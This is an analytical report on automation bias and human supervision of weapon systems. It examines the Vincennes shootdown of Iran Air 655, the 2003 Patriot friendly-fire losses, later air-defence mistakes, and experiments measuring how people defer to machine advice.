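Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Both civil and military aircraft answer in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a single Mode III code throughout its flight. The identification supervisor had aimed his query at Bandar Abbas airport as the aircraft left, but the range setting on his instrument did not follow the aircraft, so he kept querying the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor read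 and announced a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal did not recur, and the Aegis system never linked it to the airliner.

The supervisor had also checked a timetable of civil flights but had not found this one. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. One officer, however, saw the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers that this might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

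Some of the evidence that the aircraft was a fighter was weaker than it seemed. Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. On those numbers alone, the aircraft was more likely to be an airliner. But other fighters also used the airport, and a battle made a fighter more likely. Eleven Iranian F-4s had taken off from there during a clash in April.

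The crew also treated the pilot's silence as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. But according to the task force's own briefing, neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency, so the crew could not use silence there to distinguish between them. An airliner might have answered on the civil distress frequency, but the Fogarty report says the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was climbing out and talking to controllers. The report adds that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

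### A climb reported as a descent

Rogers had his superior's approval to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about aircraft, then began calling out on the ship's internal circuit that it was losing height. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first such call.

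Fogarty could not explain from the data why the coordinator perceived a dive when his own screen must have shown the altitude rising, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person convinced that an event is under way interprets ambiguous data to fit it and rejects or misperceives data that do not fit. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring the ship's warnings, and he perceived a dive because a fighter about to attack might well dive.

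This diagnosis is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test it. The report also suggests that the coordinator may simply have confused altitude with range on his display, or called out ranges, which were falling, and been misheard. Expectation could still explain why nobody questioned him.

Rogers favoured another explanation, confusion over track numbers. Ships on the shared data link gave each aircraft a track number. Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, while Sides called it 4131. The system matched the two tracks and kept 4131, and 4474 passed to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

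The Fogarty report denies that any such crossover occurred, because no two aircraft held the same number on the link at once. That does not quite answer Rogers, who objects that a number moved from one aircraft to another. The report's own timeline shows that the distant aircraft had the number 4474 by 06:51, and that an operator on Vincennes called it up for five seconds at 06:52, when that aircraft's speed was 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, though it never went much above 380. But according to the same timeline, Vincennes's system had dropped 4474 by the time the main reports of descent began, so a mix-up could have started the belief that the airliner was descending but hardly accounts for the repeated reports that followed.

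In her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) used regression and correlation to compare the figures witnesses remembered with those on the tapes. She found support for Rogers and concluded that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought. In her analysis, the central failure was that the crew did not tell two aircraft apart and had no working feedback to correct the mistake. Her evidence is limited, because memories that match the second aircraft do not prove that anyone was reading its data at the time, and some of her material came from interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the answer. A later paper from the same school, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. The two accounts are compatible, because a crew that expects a diving fighter is more likely to accept an answer about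 the wrong aircraft.

### Agreement without independence

Three other members of the watch supported the coordinator's report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that it was not clear they had reached that view independently. Independent reports would have been much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack and an airliner were equally likely beforehand, and that a report of descent is four times as likely when the aircraft is attacking. One report raises the probability of an attack to 80%. Four independent reports would raise it to 99.6%, but if three people are only repeating the first report, it stays at 80%.

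Some of the crew's agreement may have formed after the event. Several of them remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. In one man's case, the inquiry matched that figure to the airliner's actual altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the reported descent on the console in front of him, but he passed it on as fact. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the inquiry, adding that he had worked with these men and found them reliable. Rogers had rearranged the watch so that this officer was his main source on aircraft. He had also put a less experienced man in the post of anti-air warfare coordinator, which would normally have provided a second check. The coordinator pressed the wrong buttons in the firing sequence several times, while an operator waiting for his authorisation pressed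 a request for a guidance radar some twenty times. The petty officer calling out the descent apparently thought the coordinator weak and took the lead.

The task force commander in Bahrain also approved the engagement, on condition that Vincennes first warn the aircraft. He had no usable data link to the cruiser and knew only what its crew told him. Because he relied on the same information as the crew, his approval added little protection, according to the earlier calculation for repeated checks.

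Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the airliner with its own radar. Two of its sailors thought the aircraft was the regular civil flight and said they told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, directed a missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction and got none. He saw that it was climbing and detected no fighter radar. According to Cox, he concluded that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information than he did.

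In the slightly different 1988 record, Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course relative to Sides and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. His reasons for dismissing the threat would also apply to a harmless fighter, so he may have become more certain that the aircraft was civilian when he retold the story later. In both versions, he had an independent reason for doubt and did not pass it on to Rogers, who was about to fire.

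### The dispute over cause

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no discipline. Crowe went further, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have had to assume the unidentified aircraft was hostile, because it took off from a military airfield during a battle, flew straight at the ship and answered no warnings. Rogers had known about it for under five minutes. Crowe thought the report that the aircraft was descending probably hadn't settled the issue, since a fighter at 13,000 feet could still attack from nine miles away. He held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

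General George Crist, whose Central Command was responsible for the Gulf, also thought the decision was correct given what Rogers knew. But he wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The sequence of events partly supports this. Rogers could have fired at 20 miles and chose not to. Two things changed in the next minute and a half. The aircraft came closer, and people told him it was diving. The shorter distance alone might have persuaded him to fire, because the ship's defences became less effective inside ten miles. But the Fogarty report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so an accurate report of a steady climb would have given him a reason to wait.

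Crowe's argument also makes human control look weaker than he perhaps intended. If Rogers would have fired at a climbing aircraft too, the check was already weak before anyone misread the altitude, because the aircraft's crew had to prove it was harmless and had no good way to do so. Crist ordered a correction to the directive that labelled everything from Iran an assumed enemy.

Critics inside the Navy blamed the captain for being there at all. Carlson published his view in the Navy's professional journal in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that officers in the Gulf called the ship "Robo Cruiser", and that Carlson, after watching the ship for a month, did not think restraint "was her long suit". A U.S. Naval Institute article reports that in June headquarters ordered Vincennes to back off from an Iranian warship and just observe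 it. Rogers's memoir gives a different date for the episode and presents him as the cautious one.

That morning, Cox writes, Rogers had taken his ship 50 miles from its assigned station before the squadron commander countermanded the move. He turned back at full speed when the helicopter reported fire, which was a short burst and probably a warning. Standing orders forbade him to enter Iranian waters, and the admiral who allowed him to fire on the boats did not know he had done so. On this account, Rogers was partly responsible for the shortage of time. A commander who is farther away, or who isn't already fighting boats, has more time to identify an aircraft.

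The design of the displays made checking harder. The large screens that Rogers used showed an aircraft's course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. To see the altitude, he or an adviser had to look at a small readout on a console, and Rogers said he left those readouts to operators who could read them better. Crowe insisted that Aegis had performed as designed, and pointed out that nobody had claimed it could identify types of aircraft. But he recommended that the large screen show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and asked for more work to separate vital information from the rest.

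The ship had correct altitude data on board, and a human was in the loop, since the missiles could not launch until Rogers turned his key. But Rogers received the data through other people's spoken reports. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's information alone. More trust in the machine would have helped here, but in 2003 American Patriot crews trusted a machine that had misidentified friendly aircraft.

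Training was the remaining possible cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, from August 1988, reports that the crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including a drill with a hostile aircraft among commercial flights, but had never experienced the pressure of battle. Congress's auditors had just complained that operational tests of Aegis lacked realistic stress. The Fogarty report considers the crew adequately trained, but it describes an exercise off the Philippines in May in which they picked out 17 attacking aircraft from the surrounding traffic mainly by Mode IV, a coded reply that identifies friendly forces. Airliners don't send that reply, so the exercise did little to prepare the crew to tell an airliner from an enemy aircraft. Because of its hurried deployment, the ship had also missed two exercises meant for vessels bound for the Gulf.

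### TADMUS

Fogarty recommended a study of how stress affects crews in modern warships, and Crist wanted the Navy to build measures of human performance into its battle simulations. The Navy's main response was a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began in 1990. Two of its psychologists, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, collected the results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

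The researchers found that experienced officers in a combat information centre seldom compare options. They recognise a familiar pattern in the data, or construct a story that explains it, and act on that. Scenario fulfillment therefore seems to be an ordinary and usually efficient way of thinking that started from a wrong premise. The finding also suggests improving how officers assess the situation, since better methods of choosing between firing and waiting do little for an officer who is sure he is facing an F-14.

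One part of the programme therefore built experimental displays that showed a contact's recent history and the evidence for and against each identification. Another part trained crews to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, leaders to give short summaries of the situation, and teams to review their own mistakes after each exercise. Teams with this training communicated and performed better in simulated battles, and the Navy adopted the debriefing method for its ships. Because the trials scored teamwork and decisions in simulators, with no lives at risk, they do not show how much less often a trained crew would fire on an airliner.

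## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

The radar on the Vincennes tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew came to believe something different from what it showed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries made the opposite mistake by trusting computers that had classified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Three airmen died. Between those two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

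### Automatic and semi-automatic

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Two soldiers in a van supervise each battery. When the radar detects an object, a computer classifies it by its flight path and other signs, such as whether it answers an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew adds information the computer lacks, such as which friendly aircraft are flying in the area, and applies the rules of engagement.

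A Patriot operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, where the system fires only if she authorises it, but only on the loop in automatic mode, where it fires unless she stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement. He traces the mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

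When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast for people to control every step. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the creed that followed: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

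### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not respond to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

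The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributory causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. A loss of power might have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 too, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a cause.

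The computer identified hostile missiles partly by the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew treated that silence as confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice. Independent evidence would have had to come from outside the battery, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it was firing automatically.

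The inquiry puts the crew's decision time at about a minute, whereas Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. They may have measured from different moments. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but said they had been trained to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. US Central Command (CENTCOM) concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). CENTCOM found no negligence.

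### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the battery's operators saw spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered which targets were real.

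After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that on 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. If the interference affected both radars, the second report did not independently confirm the first.

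In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker. There was no missile, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

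Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". It is therefore uncertain whether anyone deliberately authorised the shot, but in neither account did anyone check the track against other evidence before the launch. The standby rule gave the battalion officer a veto, but Hawley says the officer did not understand what lifting standby would do. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight.

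### Eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired on eleven targets in the war. Hawley counts nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. Eleven engagements are too few to establish a reliable rate. Even if the engagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, compared the same two losses with the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days it considered, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. The two figures are compatible because there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. When real targets are that scarce, even a tiny rate of misclassification can make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets fired on, just as a good warning system in peacetime produces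 mostly false alarms.

The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth. But the Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks and were poorly suited to this war, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

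Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews had come to place "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the crews' training had not included the warnings. That training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills", and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. The board concluded that soldiers with such limited training should not operate such a deadly weapon.

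This case study covered two events and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often a better-trained crew would have held its fire. Hawley was also not neutral, since by his own account he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board separately reached similar conclusions, though partly from the same Army evidence.

Hawley later reviewed twenty years of Army studies on how soldiers worked with Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed the incident widely. Evaluators had noticed several of the problems with crews, but they usually attributed them to training and deferred them, and most were never addressed.

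### The ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), published the year before the Army fielded Patriot. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove her from the system. But they still leave her the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, as Bainbridge observes in a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018). These are the rare, hard cases, and the designers have automated the easy ones that would have given her practice.

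Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator of an industrial process brings the output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who only watches the machine gradually loses this skill. When the machine fails, she has to diagnose the fault and take over in a situation that is by definition unusual. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, which a Patriot crew has little of.

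Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Making people keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write entries without thinking about them.

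As Bainbridge's argument predicts, the Patriot crews had to handle the cases that the computer got wrong. But there is little sign that they had lost a skill through disuse, as she also argued operators would, because their training had never taught them much about judging doubtful tracks. More practice in running the system by hand would restore a lost skill, but these crews first needed practice on cases in which the computer was wrong.

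### When supervision makes no difference

Hawley concludes in *Patriot Wars* that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated". The operator has the power to refuse in both semi-automatic and automatic mode, but if the operator approves every recommendation, semi-automatic mode has the same results as automatic mode, slightly later. Hawley reports that officials considered a weapon to be under "positive human control" even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) proposes a stricter test, in which the decision to shoot must result from conscious reasoning rather than from going along with the machine.

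Training may not be able to meet this test. The same report describes a Catch-22 in which designers automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then rely on people to recognise when the machine is wrong. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, his remark about untrained crews also applies to some extent to trained ones. He points to organisations that stay reliable under pressure, such as air traffic control and nuclear submarines, but they depend on long experience and a culture of wariness that Patriot units lacked.

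### The case for speed

Defenders of the automatic mode usually argue that slower control would let missiles through. Hawley accepts this for a mass attack, in which operators who distrust the machine could be overwhelmed. Suppose, for illustration, that a second look stops half of all wrong engagements but takes so long that one real missile in ten gets through. Applied to the eleven targets of 2003, it would on average have saved one aircraft and let 0.9 missiles through. Commanders feared that those missiles might carry chemical warheads, so the second look could have done more harm than good.

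Iran's attack on Al-Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 shows why armies want Patriot's speed. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits American and Qatari Patriot batteries with defeating the attack without casualties. A Qatari general quoted by Janes said the defenders shot down seven missiles and then 11 of another 12. But firing interceptors can also endanger people below. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair conclude with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated interceptor passed over a residential area in Bahrain in March 2026, and that its explosion at low altitude probably caused most of the damage to homes.

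The argument is weaker for the Tornado, because the missile that the crew thought they saw was aimed at their radar, not at the troops they were protecting. This gave them more reason to wait than if a warhead had been falling on a camp. Waiting was still a risk, since a battery without its radar could not have protected anyone from the next ballistic missile. But the F-16's missile the next day damaged a radar and injured nobody, which gives some idea, though from a single case, of the harm that waiting might have done.

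### What retraining and new rules achieved

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in the war, but they also launched nothing and faced no more missiles, so this is not evidence that people were judging targets better. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017, although Hawley pointed out that approval from above often takes too long against a ballistic missile.

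In 2006 the Army tested its revised software and a larger command post. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluation centre concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the training standard provided. Instructors later added cases like those of 2003 to their courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classification. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

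A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer recognises it as one. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where there was only an F/A-18, so the rule would not have covered either case. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, added recommendations that addressed identification more directly, including an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

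### Later incidents

Air-defence crews have since made similar mistakes with other equipment. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had not realigned their unit after moving it, which made the airliner appear to come from the wrong direction. The investigators also reported that the crew had fired without approval when they could not reach their command centre. The crew that shot down the Tornado had also acted on faulty information while out of contact with headquarters.

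In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea as it returned to its carrier. The Navy's investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, found that the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile headed for another F/A-18, whose crew considered ejecting, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the group had spent hours fighting real drones and missiles, so the crew had more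 reason than the Patriot crews to believe another missile was coming.

On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six aviators survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but no final finding on the cause appears to be public. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect that a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a missile battery, shot them down. If they are right, a pilot or his controllers probably made the mistake, and the case has little bearing on how crews supervise a system like Patriot.

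## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Hawley's study of the Patriot losses had no comparison group. Researchers can create one in an experiment by giving the same problem to people with and without a machine's advice, or by varying whether the advice is right. Experimenters divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses something the machine did not flag. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called *algorithm aversion*.

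Whether she ought to change her mind depends on how accurate she and the machine are. On a question with two possible answers, let *q* be the probability that her first answer is right and *r* the probability that the machine is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the probability that she is right is

*q*(1−*r*) / (*q*(1−*r*) + (1−*q*)*r*).

When a person and a machine disagree, the person is more likely to be right than wrong only if her accuracy, *q*, is greater than the machine's, *r*. Someone who is right 72% of the time should therefore keep her answer if the machine is right half the time. If the machine is right 80% of the time, she should accept its answer, because her chance of being right when they disagree is only 39%. In practice, she seldom knows how accurate the machine is.

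### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited through a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

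Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

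The main measure was how often people switched. In the paper's summary tables, cadets switched in 14% of advised rounds and the public in 23%, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6% and does not explain the difference. On either set of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them.

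Switching can be correct, so Kahn and colleagues also examined the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates come from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background, and attitudes to AI.

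The paper suggests that training explains the gap but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for that score. But the regression finds no effect of AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience on which the cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. If West Point does protect its cadets, the reason is probably not their knowledge of AI, at least as measured by this index. Selection, diligence or general practice in making decisions would fit the data equally well.

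In the earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found a larger role for AI background. They gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

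Their curve counts every switch, right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than error. Its upper end also depends on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching by practice score is easier to interpret. People who got every practice round right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This fits the formula above, under which people with a lower *q* should give way more often.

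### Events that the machine does not flag

The aircraft task could not measure errors of omission, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice. *Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report for NASA, describes an experiment that could. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator for a little over an hour, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

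The aid raised overall performance from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. But students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, though a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the errors. If their habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on a little over a fifth of events. These students thought the aid less reliable than it was, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still did not check it enough.

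Part of the difficulty is the *vigilance decrement*, in which people get worse at detecting a rare event the longer they watch for it. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force was worried about its radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and had to report an occasional double jump. They became noticeably worse within about half an hour, the same limit that Hawley cites for Patriot crews. Psychologists still disagree over whether boredom or the effort of sustained attention causes the decline.

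Rarity causes misses even when the observer is fresh. Suppose that the evidence in a picture varies around 0 if there is no target and around *d* if there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a share *p* of pictures contain a target, an observer makes the fewest errors by reporting one whenever the evidence exceeds

*d*/2 + ln((1−*p*)/*p*)/*d*.

With *d* = 3, the observer's threshold is 1.5 when half the pictures contain a target, and she misses 7% of the targets. When only one picture in a hundred contains a target, her threshold rises to about 3 and she misses half. She is right to demand stronger evidence because most doubtful pictures are now harmless, but she would have caught nearly all the targets she misses at the old threshold. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found a smaller increase in misses, from about 7% of targets when half the images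 contained one to about 30% when one in a hundred did. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with an incoming missile, the observer should lower her threshold again, although peacetime experience leads her to raise it.

An automated aid leaves people fewer events to find for themselves. Skitka's unaided students had an event to find every 40 seconds, while students with the aid had an unannounced event only every eleven minutes. A more reliable aid would have left even fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

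### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report much higher rates of deference. Their participants played drone operators and saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, listened to a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random in half the trials.

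When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Accuracy could fall below half because participants' first answers were mostly right, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was usually wrong when it disagreed. Giving the robot a physical body or a human appearance made little difference to its influence.

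Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and under the formula, people with those beliefs should defer. Their mistake was to trust the robot's ability when nobody had told them whether its earlier advice was right and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. They also couldn't check the symbol again, because it had disappeared. Because no participant received advice from a human, the experiments cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a human.

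Two comparisons suggest that people may not respond differently to advice from a machine than to advice from a human. In the West Point study, cadets switched after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones, which was not a significant difference. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then gave them a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. These changes are not errors, because the dilemma had no correct answer. Some may not be due to the advice, because the study had no group that answered repeatedly without it.

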